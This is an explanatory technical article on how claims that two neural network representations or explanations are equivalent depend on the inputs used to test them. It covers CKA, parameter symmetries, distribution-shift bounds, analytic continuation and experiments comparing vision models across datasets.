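# How the equivalence of neural network representations depends on the inputs used to test it

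## What does it mean for two representations to be equivalent?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. An input, such as a photograph or a sentence, enters the network as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero (the ReLU rule). The last layer produces the output, which may be a label, a score or the next word of a text. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Even if the finished network works well, its developers may not be able to explain how it arrives at its outputs.

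A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a particular input. A layer's activations together form the network's representation, or encoding, of that input, and researchers also use "representation" for the rule that turns inputs into activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) of ways to compare networks, gives the usual formal definition. The representation at a layer is a table with N rows and D columns, which holds the layer's D activations for each of N fixed inputs. It therefore depends on which inputs are chosen, since different inputs would produce different activations.

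Interpretability researchers try to work out from such numbers what a network computes. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property off the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A feature dictionary is a learned set of directions in activation space. A weighted sum of a few of these directions approximates a given list of activations, and researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) ties the behaviour to a set of inputs by formally defining a "task" as a subset of all possible texts.

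An input distribution describes which kinds of inputs occur and how often. Let P be the distribution used to compare two descriptions of a network, and Q the distribution of inputs the network receives in use. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. For example, if the test scans come from one hospital and the scans in daily use come from hospitals abroad, the scanners, patients and other conditions will differ.

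### The four parts of an equivalence claim

Two descriptions are equivalent on P when they differ by no more than a stated tolerance, under a stated measure, on inputs drawn from P. A complete claim therefore names the objects compared, the measure of difference, the tolerance and the distribution. A formula from Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, has a place for each. They wanted to quantify how much freedom there is to change a network's weights while it still implements the same function, give or take some noise, and for that purpose they defined a "behavioral loss":

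L(θ | θ*, D) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖², summed over the n inputs x in D

Here θ* stands for the network's actual weights, θ for an alternative setting, and f for the output that each setting produces. The objects are the two settings, the measure is the average squared distance between their outputs, and the training dataset D serves as P. The two settings count as the same if this distance is below the tolerance ε. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the choice of ε as an open problem and suggest choosing it to suit the research question; for several models trained on one task from different random starting points, ε could be scaled to the spread between them. A loss of zero guarantees identical outputs on every input in D but not on other inputs, which the formula doesn't include.

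A toy example shows how equivalence depends on the objects compared, the measure, the tolerance and the set of inputs P. Take photographs whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and let L and R be the average brightness of the left and right halves. Encoding A stores L, and encoding B stores 2R. P consists of evenly lit photographs, taken either in daylight (brightness above 0.7) or at night (below 0.3), in which L and R differ by up to 0.01. Suppose the measure is the largest gap between A's number and half of B's. On P this gap is 0.01, so A and B are equivalent with a tolerance of 0.05 but not with a tolerance of 0.001. If the measure omits the halving, they are not equivalent even with a tolerance of 0.05, because a photograph with L = R = 0.8 gives 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B. If the objects are instead labels ("day" when A's number exceeds 0.5, or when B's exceeds 1), A and B agree on every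 photograph in P, so they are equivalent at any tolerance. But if the photographs come from a street lit from one side, with L = 0.9 and R = 0.2, half of B's number differs from A's by 0.7, and the labels differ too.

Some similarity measures give the same score after any invertible linear change to the activations, meaning any rotation, stretch or shear that a matrix can undo. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proved that such a measure cannot distinguish representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, provided that no input's activations are a linear combination of the others'. With n inputs and n neurons, the activation tables X and Y are square and have inverses, so the matrix X⁻¹Y turns X into Y exactly, whatever the two networks compute. A thousand photographs are therefore too few for such a measure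 to distinguish any two layers of a thousand neurons. The paper proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which scores how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs from 0 to 1. Rotation and overall scaling don't affect the CKA score, but stretching by different amounts in different directions does.

### Same outputs, same geometry, same readable information

In practice, "equivalent" has at least three meanings. Two networks may give the same outputs. They may have the same internal geometry, so that the distances and angles between the activations for different inputs match. Or they may carry the same readable information, so that a given type of probe can extract the same information from both.

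Two networks can produce the same outputs while representing their inputs with very different geometries. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for networks with one hidden layer. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged for every input, but the neuron's activations still contribute to every distance between inputs, and larger incoming weights can make them dominate those distances. By adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons in this way, one can bring the correlation between a ReLU network's geometry and almost any reference pattern arbitrarily close to +1 or −1 without changing the network's function. The result applies when there are few test inputs relative to the number of values in each input, which is common with images; for 100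 test images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough. The proof establishes that such networks exist, but training may well favour particular ones. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest total size makes the geometry unique again.

Two networks can have the same geometry in a hidden layer and still give different outputs, because their later layers can use the same activations differently. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) notes that identical representations at the output layer yield identical behaviour.

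If two representations have the same geometry, a linear probe can read the same information from both. When all lengths and angles match, one set of activations is a rotation or mirror image of the other, so a linear probe for one network works on the other after the same rotation or reflection. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) extends this connection to imperfect matches by showing that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two networks align on average over a range of decoding tasks. However, linear probes can also read the same information from representations with different geometries. For example, multiplying one neuron's activations by ten changes the distances between inputs a great deal, but a probe can compensate by dividing that neuron's weight by ten.

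How much information can be read from a representation depends on the method used to read it. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that allowing a larger family of translations between two representations never lowers their measured similarity. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, and in every pair the similarity was lowest when they allowed only rotations, higher when they also allowed overall rescaling, and highest with arbitrary linear maps and shifts. They also joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connecting layer and measured how much accuracy the combined network kept. It almost always kept over 95 per cent of the original accuracy when the two representations were nearly translatable into each other, and often did when they were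 not. Almudévar and Ortega explain that a task does not require networks to keep all the same information, so two networks can label animals equally well even if only one retains the background colour. Equal performance therefore does not guarantee equal readable information beyond what the task requires. Their evidence comes only from image classifiers, and they leave open whether the pattern carries over to the transformer networks behind language models.

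### Equivalences that hold for every input

Some equivalences need no testing because they follow from algebra. Write a network with one hidden layer as f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ applies the same non-linear rule to each neuron separately. Reorder the hidden neurons by a permutation Π and carry their outgoing weights along. As *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) sets out, σ commutes with the reordering, so

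W₂Πᵀσ(ΠW₁x) = W₂ΠᵀΠσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

for every x. The number of such reorderings is enormous. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives it as at least the product of the factorials of the layer widths, which comes to 3,628,800 for a single layer of ten neurons and to about 13 trillion for two.

When there is no non-linearity between two layers, their weights can be changed in even more ways without affecting the output. One can multiply the hidden activations by any invertible matrix G and undo this in the next layer, since (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x. A ReLU between the layers generally prevents this. For example, a half turn takes the activations (1, 0) to (−1, 0), ReLU replaces them with (0, 0), and no later rotation can recover the lost value. The linear case still applies in many parts of a transformer. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of these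 exact symmetries, lists invertible changes inside every attention head (the component that mixes information from different words) and reorderings of the heads. For some simple architectures, all the symmetries are known. In tanh networks, under known conditions, two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by reorderings and sign flips. ReLU networks can have additional, hidden symmetries.

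Two networks that agree on every input in a test set P may still differ on other inputs. Suppose that two ReLU neurons receive positive sums for every input in P. ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged, so the layer is linear on P. Rotating the two sums slightly and undoing the rotation in the next layer therefore preserves the network's outputs on P, as long as the sums stay positive. The original and altered networks can give different outputs for an input that makes one of the sums negative. Tests on P alone would not distinguish this accidental equivalence from an exact one.

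Ordinary training produces such cases too. Theiss and colleagues trained small ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on the XOR problem, where the correct output is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, found six distinct solutions in two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions over the rest of the input space, and their internal geometries are nearly uncorrelated.

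Zhao and colleagues distinguish between weight changes that preserve a network's output on all inputs, on a particular batch of data, or only on average over a distribution. The last condition is the weakest, because individual outputs can differ as long as the differences cancel out on average. They note that networks related in this way should perform similarly on data from that distribution, but not necessarily on data from another.

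### Invariant statements

A statement is invariant if it is true of every description in a class of equivalent descriptions. Larger classes have fewer invariant statements. "Neuron 17 responds to dogs" is not invariant under reordering, because shuffling the neurons may move the dog-responding neuron to position 230. "Some neuron in this layer responds to dogs" remains true after reordering, but in a linear layer it need not remain true after rotation, which can spread the response over many neurons. "A linear probe can detect dogs from this layer" holds after either change.

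Interpretability researchers want invariant statements because any other statement may reflect a choice that the network's behaviour does not determine. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of two weight matrices in an attention head that affect the output only through their product. A striking pattern in one of the matrices may be specific to that factorisation, which is one of infinitely many. The same difficulty arises for circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Sun and Toneva summarise its finding as a many-to-many relation, in which one circuit can support several high-level algorithms and several circuits can support one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also mentions a pragmatic reply, which is to require only that an explanation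 predict the network's behaviour or allow people to control it. That weakens the demand for uniqueness, but the predictions still have to hold on some set of inputs.

The set of inputs also determines which descriptions are in the class. In the earlier example of two photograph encodings, A and B belong to the same class on evenly lit pictures. The statement "the encoding gives the brightness of the picture to within 0.01, up to scale" is therefore invariant on those pictures, but "the encoding ignores the right half" is not, because it is true of A and false of B. If we add enough unevenly lit photographs, A's class no longer includes any encoding that depends appreciably on the right half. "The encoding ignores the right half" then becomes invariant too, even though A has not changed.

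If the measure is the largest difference on any single input, new inputs can only remove descriptions from the class and so can only lengthen the list. If the measure is an average, new inputs can also add descriptions to the class. For example, two probes that disagree on 10 of 100 inputs are not equivalent at a tolerance of 5 per cent, but adding 900 easy inputs on which they agree lowers the disagreement rate to 1 per cent, and they then count as equivalent. An auditor who knows a network only through its behaviour on P can rely on a statement about Q only if every description in the class for P supports it. A and B give opposite labels for the street lit from one side, so the auditor cannot rely on either label.

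## How much does agreement on tested inputs say about other inputs?

Two encodings may agree on P because they compute the same thing, or because they track different quantities that are correlated on P. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations on P are z and z + e, where z and e are independent and follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, with variances 1 and 0.01. The second neuron is then a slightly noisy copy of the first. Encoding A reads the first neuron, and encoding B reads the second. On Q, both activations are Gaussian with variance 1, but they are independent of each other. For example, the first activation could represent how favourable the text of a film review is, and the second the star rating printed above it. Shuffling the ratings among reviews would remove the correlation found in ordinary reviews.

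Both encodings are linear readouts, which multiply the activation vector a by a list of weights and add up the results. The weights are w = (1, 0) for A and v = (0, 1) for B. Their readings differ by (w − v)ᵀa, and the average square of this difference is

E[(wᵀa − vᵀa)²] = (w − v)ᵀM(w − v), where M = E[aaᵀ].

The second-moment matrix M has the average square of each activation on its diagonal and the average product of each pair of activations in its other entries. On P, the average squares are 1 and 1.01, and the average product is 1. On Q, both average squares are 1, and the average product is 0. Since w − v = (1, −1), the mean squared difference is 1 − 2 + 1.01 = 0.01 on P and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 on Q.

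| Comparison of A and B | On P | On Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | 0.01 | 2 |
| Squared correlation | 0.990 | 0 |
| Inputs with the same sign | 96.8% | 50% |

The squared correlation on P is 1²/(1 × 1.01) = 0.990. The last row treats each encoding as a classifier that labels an input by the sign of its reading. For two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, the signs match with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 96.8 per cent for ρ = √0.990 = 0.995 and 50 per cent for ρ = 0.

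The statement "the encoding orders inputs by z", where z is the first activation, is exactly true of A. On P it is nearly true of B, which puts 96.8 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs in the right order. A researcher who tested both encodings on P might well call the statement invariant, apart from some noise. But on Q it is false of B, which orders pairs no better than chance.

### Which encodings can a test tell apart?

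Two linear encodings agree perfectly on P exactly when M(w − v) = 0, which means that w − v lies in M's null space (the vectors that M turns into zero). If M(w − v) = 0, the formula above gives a mean squared difference of zero. Conversely, if the encodings agree perfectly, the mean squared difference is zero, so (w − v)ᵀa must be zero on practically every input. M(w − v) is the average of a multiplied by (w − v)ᵀa, so it is also zero.

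In the example, the noise e means that the null space contains only the zero vector, so A and B are close but not identical on P. Without the noise, every entry of M is 1 and M maps (1, −1) to zero. Any two weights that add up to 1, such as (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) or (100, −99), then recover z perfectly, and no number of tests on P could distinguish them. But on Q, the mean squared difference between A and the encoding with weights (100, −99) is 19,602.

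Widening the support of P, the set of inputs that P can produce, can only shrink a class of exactly agreeing encodings or leave it unchanged. In the noiseless example, adding inputs with activations (1, 0) leaves A as the only linear encoding in its class. Agreement on the old inputs requires the weights to add up to 1, and agreement on the new ones requires the first weight to be 1. More generally, in a layer of D neurons, two linear readouts that agree exactly on D linearly independent activation vectors agree on every activation vector.

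If a test only requires the average disagreement to stay within a tolerance, testing on a wider range of inputs can also make more representations count as equivalent. In the previous section, for example, easy inputs lowered the average disagreement between two probes. An average over a broad mixture of inputs is therefore more informative alongside separate figures for each kind of input.

### From a sample to P, and from P to Q

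An auditor has only a finite sample from P. Suppose two descriptions give the same answer on all n sampled inputs. If their true disagreement rate on P is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. So if the descriptions agree on all of 3,000 sampled inputs, their disagreement rate on P is below about 0.1 per cent, at the same confidence level.

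The calculation assumes the inputs are independent, so 3,000 prompts generated from thirty templates may be much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent ones. It also assumes the auditor chose both descriptions before seeing the sample. If someone adjusted a probe until it matched another on those 3,000 inputs, the two agree partly because of the adjustment.

If no input is more than K times as likely under Q as under P, the disagreement rate on Q is at most K times the rate on P. This is because the disagreement rate is the total probability of the inputs on which the descriptions disagree, and each of those inputs is at most K times as likely under Q. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) gives the same bound for squared errors.

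For example, suppose French messages make up 1 per cent of the test messages and half of those in deployment, and the mix of messages within each language is the same in both. Then K is 50, and a clean sample of 3,000 limits disagreement in deployment to about 5 per cent. Two descriptions that disagree on one French message in ten, and on no English ones, would reach that limit, because they would disagree on 0.1 per cent of messages from P and 5 per cent from Q. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 15,000.

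If some deployment messages are in Korean and none of the test messages are, K is infinite. The test then gives no information about the Korean messages, and the descriptions could disagree on all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise explains that two learning problems can match in every observation from the source data and still require different predictions in a region those data never cover.

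K, the maximum of Q/P, can be infinite even when P and Q overlap. This happens for two bell curves with the same variance and different means, because the ratio of their densities grows without limit in one tail. The average of the squared ratio can then be used instead of the maximum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rate on Q is at most the square root of the product of E_P[(Q/P)²] and the rate on P. For curves with variance 1 and means a distance d apart, E_P[(Q/P)²] equals exp(d²). If the rate on P is 0.1 per cent, the upper limit on the rate on Q is about 5 per cent for d = 1 and 23 per cent for d = 2. For d = 3 it is above 100 per cent, so it is useless. Kalavasis and colleagues point to this exponential growth as a reason to look for other kinds of guarantee.

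A bound based on total variation distance applies even when P and Q don't overlap. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. The inputs on which two descriptions disagree form one such set, so the disagreement rates under P and Q cannot differ by more than this distance. In the French example the distance is 0.49, which gives a limit of about 49 per cent, far looser than the 5 per cent from the ratio bound.

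Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, raise two objections to the total variation distance (which they write with an extra factor of 2). It cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It is also stricter than necessary, because it takes every set of inputs into account, including sets on which no two classifiers under study would ever disagree. Their alternative starts from a fixed class H of classifiers and considers only the sets on which two members of H differ:

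d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 · max |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H

The distance d_HΔH between the distribution of tested inputs, P, and the distribution of new inputs, Q, is twice the largest difference between P and Q in how often two classifiers in H disagree (strictly a supremum, since there may be no pair that reaches it). The disagreement rate between any two classifiers in H therefore changes by at most half of d_HΔH between P and Q. Unlike total variation, d_HΔH can be estimated from unlabelled samples, provided that H has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that members of H can label in every possible combination). This suits an auditor who wants to compare two descriptions and may have no correct answers for the new inputs.

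All three bounds are valid for the signs of A and B, which differ on 3.2 per cent of inputs on P and 50 per cent on Q, but none would have been much use to the auditor. The ratio bound gives no limit, because pairs of activations far from the diagonal are vastly more likely under Q. The total variation distance is at least 0.85, since the two activations are within 0.23 of each other on 97.9 per cent of inputs from P but only 13.0 per cent from Q, so the limit on disagreement on Q is no better than 88 per cent. For Ben-David and colleagues' bound, let H contain every classifier that labels inputs by the sign of a linear readout. Two such classifiers disagree on a pair of opposite wedges. The wedges whose probability differs most between P and Q lie around the diagonal and contain 86 per cent of P and 14 per cent of Q. Half of d_HΔH is therefore 0.72, and the limit is about 75 per cent.

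These figures also assume that we know P and Q exactly. When Ben-David and colleagues use samples to bound a classifier's error on new data, they add a term that grows with the VC dimension and shrinks with the sample size. For a linear probe with 1,000 weights, getting this term below 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence would take about 60 million unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz, 2023) evaluated existing bounds of this kind for large networks on image classification and found all of them vacuous, meaning that they excluded no possible error rate. Much of the looseness came from the terms that account for finite samples. Combining the bounds with data-dependent PAC-Bayes analysis, a newer technique, tightened them considerably. Where the two domains overlapped, importance weighting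 gave the tightest bound that could be estimated. It weights each test input by how much more likely that input is under Q.

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a more recent approach called testable learning with distribution shift. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either produce a predictor with low error or reject the target sample.

### Simple functions allow stronger conclusions

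The general bounds are weak partly because they allow almost any pattern of disagreement. If both descriptions are simple, agreement on P can support stronger conclusions about other inputs. For the two linear readouts, the ratio K is infinite, but M still limits how much their difference can grow from P to Q. M's smallest eigenvalue on P is about 0.005, so a difference vector w − v of length 1 produces a mean squared difference of at least 0.005 on P. On Q the same vector produces exactly 1. The mean squared difference between any two linear readouts is therefore at most about 200 times as large on Q as on P. A and B nearly reach this limit, with a mean squared difference of 0.01 on P and 2 on Q. A later section applies similar reasoning to feature dictionaries.

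Kalavasis and colleagues prove a result of this kind for polynomials. Let f and g be polynomials of degree at most d, and let Q be log-concave, a family that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes. If no input is more than R times as likely under P as under Q, then

E_Q[(f − g)²] ≤ C_d · R^(2d) · E_P[(f − g)²],

where C_d depends only on the degree. The ratio runs the opposite way from K, so Q may contain inputs that P never produces. For instance, P could be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and Q uniform from 0 to 10, which makes R equal to 10. The factor R^(2d) is 100 for straight lines but ten billion for polynomials of degree 5. A second version of the theorem covers some pairs of distributions that do not overlap at all.

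Neural networks that agree on the tested inputs are not, in general, guaranteed to agree on others. Kalavasis and colleagues trained a degree-20 polynomial and a six-layer ReLU network to imitate the function sin(2πx)·sin(2πy) on a small rectangle, and plotted both over a much larger square. Outside the rectangle, the polynomial still followed the function over a significant part of the square, while the network failed completely. The experiment used only one target function in two dimensions, so it illustrates the lack of a general guarantee but does not measure how networks usually behave.

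The polynomial result can also fail when inputs are discrete. Suppose each input is a list of −1s and +1s. The functions x₁ + 1 and 0 agree on every input with x₁ = −1. If every tested input has x₁ = −1 but half of the inputs in deployment have x₁ = +1, the functions differ by 2 on that half. Kalavasis and colleagues restore the guarantee by also requiring that no single coordinate has much influence on the difference between the two functions.

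Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study a shift much like the one in the two-neuron example, where each feature keeps roughly the same distribution but the features occur in new combinations. They prove that models of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … can extrapolate under such a shift if the covariance matrix of the features is well-conditioned, meaning that the features vary by comparable amounts in every direction. A − B has this form, and the separate distributions of the two activations barely change from P to Q. But on P the variance along the diagonal is about 400 times the variance across it, so the condition fails. If e had variance 1 instead of 0.01, the ratio would be about 7, and removing the correlation while keeping each activation's distribution would raise the mean squared difference between A and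 B only from 1 to 3. Dong and Ma also note that without further assumptions on the shift, even two-layer networks have no guarantee outside the support of the training distribution.

### When agreement on a region extends everywhere

If two real-analytic functions on a connected domain (a domain in one piece) agree exactly on a small ball, they agree on the whole domain. A function is real-analytic if, near each point, it equals a power series around that point. Polynomials, the exponential function and sine are all real-analytic. When two such functions agree throughout a ball, all derivatives of their difference are zero there, so its power series is zero. This also holds at points on the ball's edge, so the functions agree slightly beyond the ball. Repeating the argument from ball to ball extends the agreement to every point of the domain.

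A stronger fact is that unless a real-analytic function on a connected open domain is zero everywhere, its zeros have no volume. Two different real-analytic functions on such a domain can therefore agree only on a set with no volume, such as a curve in a plane. *The probability of entanglement* (2007) contains a short proof of the fact about zeros, which is also the subject of Mityagin's *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (2015).

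Many language models are real-analytic functions of their input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words or parts of words. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer is real-analytic in both its weights and its embeddings if its activation function is real-analytic, as tanh and GELU are. They use this to show that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal representations, by keeping the prompts fixed and varying the weights. To compare two given models, we instead fix the weights and vary the embeddings. For texts of a given length, if two such transformers gave exactly the same output scores for every embedding in some small ball, they would give the same scores for every embedding.

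The fact about zeros implies that if two real-analytic networks agree exactly on a single input drawn at random from a continuous distribution, they are identical with probability 1. Auditors can almost never use this result, because computers round numbers and a comparison that allows for rounding errors doesn't test exact agreement. Comparing labels causes a similar problem, since picking the highest score is a step function and two networks can give the same labels with different scores.

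Text is also discrete. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 50,000¹⁰ texts of ten tokens. These correspond to a finite set of points in embedding space, which contains no ball. Different real-analytic functions can agree at all of them, just as sin(πx) and 0 agree at every whole number. Training does not determine what happens between the points either. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) notes that the training loss does not restrict a model's predictions for prompts with zero probability. Those predictions depend on the architecture and on the weights that training happened to produce. The paper's proof that transformers are analytic assumes a fixed text length, so it does not show that exact agreement on ten-token texts extends to eleven-token ones.

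Approximate agreement on a region is easier to establish than exact agreement, but it doesn't extend to other inputs in the same way. The functions x¹⁰ and 0 differ by less than 0.001 for every x between −0.5 and 0.5, but by 1,024 at x = 2. Numerical analysts describe the problem of extending a function from approximate values as ill-conditioned, and *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (2019) examines how severe the ill-conditioning is.

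Tong and colleagues trained small transformers to do modular addition, subtraction and multiplication from examples, and compared each one with a reference predictor that they could calculate. They then gradually moved the instruction's embedding away from those used in training. With one example in the prompt, the average gap between the two predictors' probabilities was 0.088 at a training instruction. The largest gap along the path averaged 0.125 when the path was a quarter as long as the typical distance between training instructions, and 0.525 when it was four times that distance. The averages cover only five small models, and some individual results varied widely, but agreement near the training data clearly did not extend far.

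The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks. ReLU(x) equals x for every x ≥ 0 but differs from it for every x < 0. No power series can describe ReLU around its kink at zero, so its values on one side of zero do not determine its values on the other. Smooth activation functions have no kink, but a similar problem arises in practice. GELU(x), a common smooth replacement for ReLU, is so close to x for x ≥ 6 that the two are the same number in 32-bit arithmetic, yet at x = −6 they differ by about 6. Researchers can instead try to calculate an upper limit on the difference between two networks over a whole region, which a later section covers.

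### Can a small shift expose any simplified explanation?

All the results so far limit how much disagreement can grow. A recent theorem instead constructs a shift that makes it grow. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) argues that no single simplified explanation of a model can remain faithful under every distribution, and that a small shift is enough to reveal the failure.

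The theorem compares a true model with the predictor obtained by following an explanation of it. It assumes that the loss, which measures how bad each prediction is, lies between 0 and some maximum, and that the average losses of the two on P differ by at most ε₀. It also assumes that the predictor is systematically wrong in some region of inputs, where its average loss exceeds the true model's by at least δ, with δ greater than ε₀. Suppose a new distribution takes a share 1 − λ of its inputs from P and a share λ from P restricted to that region. Its total variation distance from P is at most λ, and the predictor's average loss on it exceeds the true model's by at least λδ − ε₀. Choosing λ = (Δ + ε₀)/δ is therefore enough to produce an excess loss of Δ.

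The proof correctly calculates a weighted average, and we can apply it to A and B. Suppose the true label is the sign of z, so that A is always right and B is wrong on 3.2 per cent of inputs from P. The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so ε₀ is 0.032. The region consists of the inputs on which the signs differ, so δ is 1. To raise B's error rate to 10 per cent, Li's formula gives λ = 0.132, although 0.07 is enough.

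Whether this counts as a small shift depends on how much error one wants to expose. By the total variation bound, raising B from 3.2 to 10 per cent requires a distance of at least 0.068, and raising it to 50 per cent requires at least 0.468, so a small shift can reveal only a small error in this example. Li's plain-language summary overstates the theorem by adding that the shift leaves the true model unchanged. The theorem allows the true model's loss to change by up to λ times the maximum loss.

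The theorem assumes that the region exists, and this is its weakest point. Li supports the assumption with the principle that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, but this is not always true. For example, deleting a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero gives a simpler network with the same output for every input. Even if an explanation differs from the model, the differences may be too slight to produce a δ above ε₀, or may occur where the model is also wrong, so that the explanation does no worse. The theorem shows only that if an explanation has a region of serious hidden error, some shift towards that region will expose the error.

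As stated, the theorem also requires P to produce inputs from the region at least occasionally, because otherwise "P restricted to the region" is undefined. The same calculation works if we instead draw the share λ from any other distribution over the region. This version covers the Korean messages in the earlier example, about which even unlimited tests on P would reveal nothing.

Li concludes that one should collect many explanations instead of relying on one, and illustrates why with 10,000 simulated credit scores. A simple formula, in which credit utilisation matters slightly more than delinquencies, produced the scores from four features, and five machine learning models learned to predict them. SHAP, a standard method for measuring how much each feature contributes to a prediction, gave the same order for three of the models but the reverse order for a support vector machine and a convolutional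 network. "Utilisation matters more than delinquencies" is therefore not an invariant statement across these models, even though all five predict the scores with low error.

This is a good reason to compare several explanations, but the theorem does not show that a collection is safer than a single explanation. If we combine the collection into one prediction, the result is a single predictor, and the theorem applies to it too whenever it has a region of hidden error. Li's case for collections has to rest on the paper's other theorems and its experiments. A collection can still help if an auditor keeps its members separate, because the inputs on which they disagree are natural ones to check first. Comparing the members will not reveal a mistake that all of them make.

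## Do networks that look similar on one dataset look similar on another?

The bounds in the previous section cover the worst case. Experiments can test whether trained networks behave that badly, and many use CKA, the similarity score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed. Linear CKA compares two tables of activations for the same n inputs, X for one network and Y for the other, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron.

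1. Subtract from each column its average over the n inputs.
2. Compute XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, which measures how alike the network's representations of the two inputs are.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. The total is large if inputs that are alike in one network are also alike in the other. It equals ‖YᵀX‖²_F, the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX.
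4. Work out the same total for each network compared with itself, and divide by the square root of the product of these two totals, so that the score lies between 0 and 1:

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Rotating, reflecting or reordering the neurons doesn't affect the score because it leaves every dot product in step 2 unchanged, and overall scaling doesn't affect it because it cancels out in step 4. Step 1 also removes any constant added to a neuron's activations. Kornblith and colleagues wanted uneven stretching to affect the score because the activations of networks trained from different random starting points tend to vary most along similar directions, so the size of the variation carries information.

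The rows of X and Y and the averages in step 1 all come from the dataset. With many inputs, the score depends only on how the networks' activations vary, separately and together, on the test distribution P. Suppose one network has a neuron for an object's size and a neuron for its colour, a second network has a neuron for size and a neuron for texture, and the three features vary independently. If size has variance 4 and the other two have variance 1, CKA is 16/17, or 0.94. For the same two networks on a dataset where size has variance 1 and the others have variance 4, CKA is 1/17, or 0.06.

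### 64 vision models on 23 datasets

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues measured how much the similarity between networks depends on the dataset. They took 64 vision models, all trained on large and varied image collections, and computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs on each of 23 datasets, which ranged from everyday photographs to textures and medical scans. For every two datasets, they then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The mean correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

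A high correlation means that the pairs of models most alike on one dataset tend to be the most alike on the other, but it ignores the general level of the scores. If three pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one dataset and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on another, the correlation is 1, although every score has fallen by 0.4. An equivalence claim with a fixed tolerance, such as "CKA above 0.8", would hold for the first pair on one dataset and fail on the other.

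The similarity scores varied between datasets, most for pairs of networks with moderate average similarity and least for pairs whose average was very high or very low. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a pair that averages 0.98 on a scale ending at 1 has little room to vary.

The training objective had the largest effect on how well the pattern of similarities persisted across datasets. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Image-text models, which learn to match pictures with captions, had the most similar representations overall. Supervised models, which learn from labelled images, gave the least consistent results, especially in comparisons with image-text models. Architecture mattered little, and model size somewhat more. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that networks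 trained with labels or captions learn particular categories, and that the resulting features suit other kinds of image poorly. They also suggest that the layer they examined in self-supervised models may lie further from the task output. The effect of the objective is also hard to separate fully from that of the training data, because only image-text models were trained on the very largest datasets.

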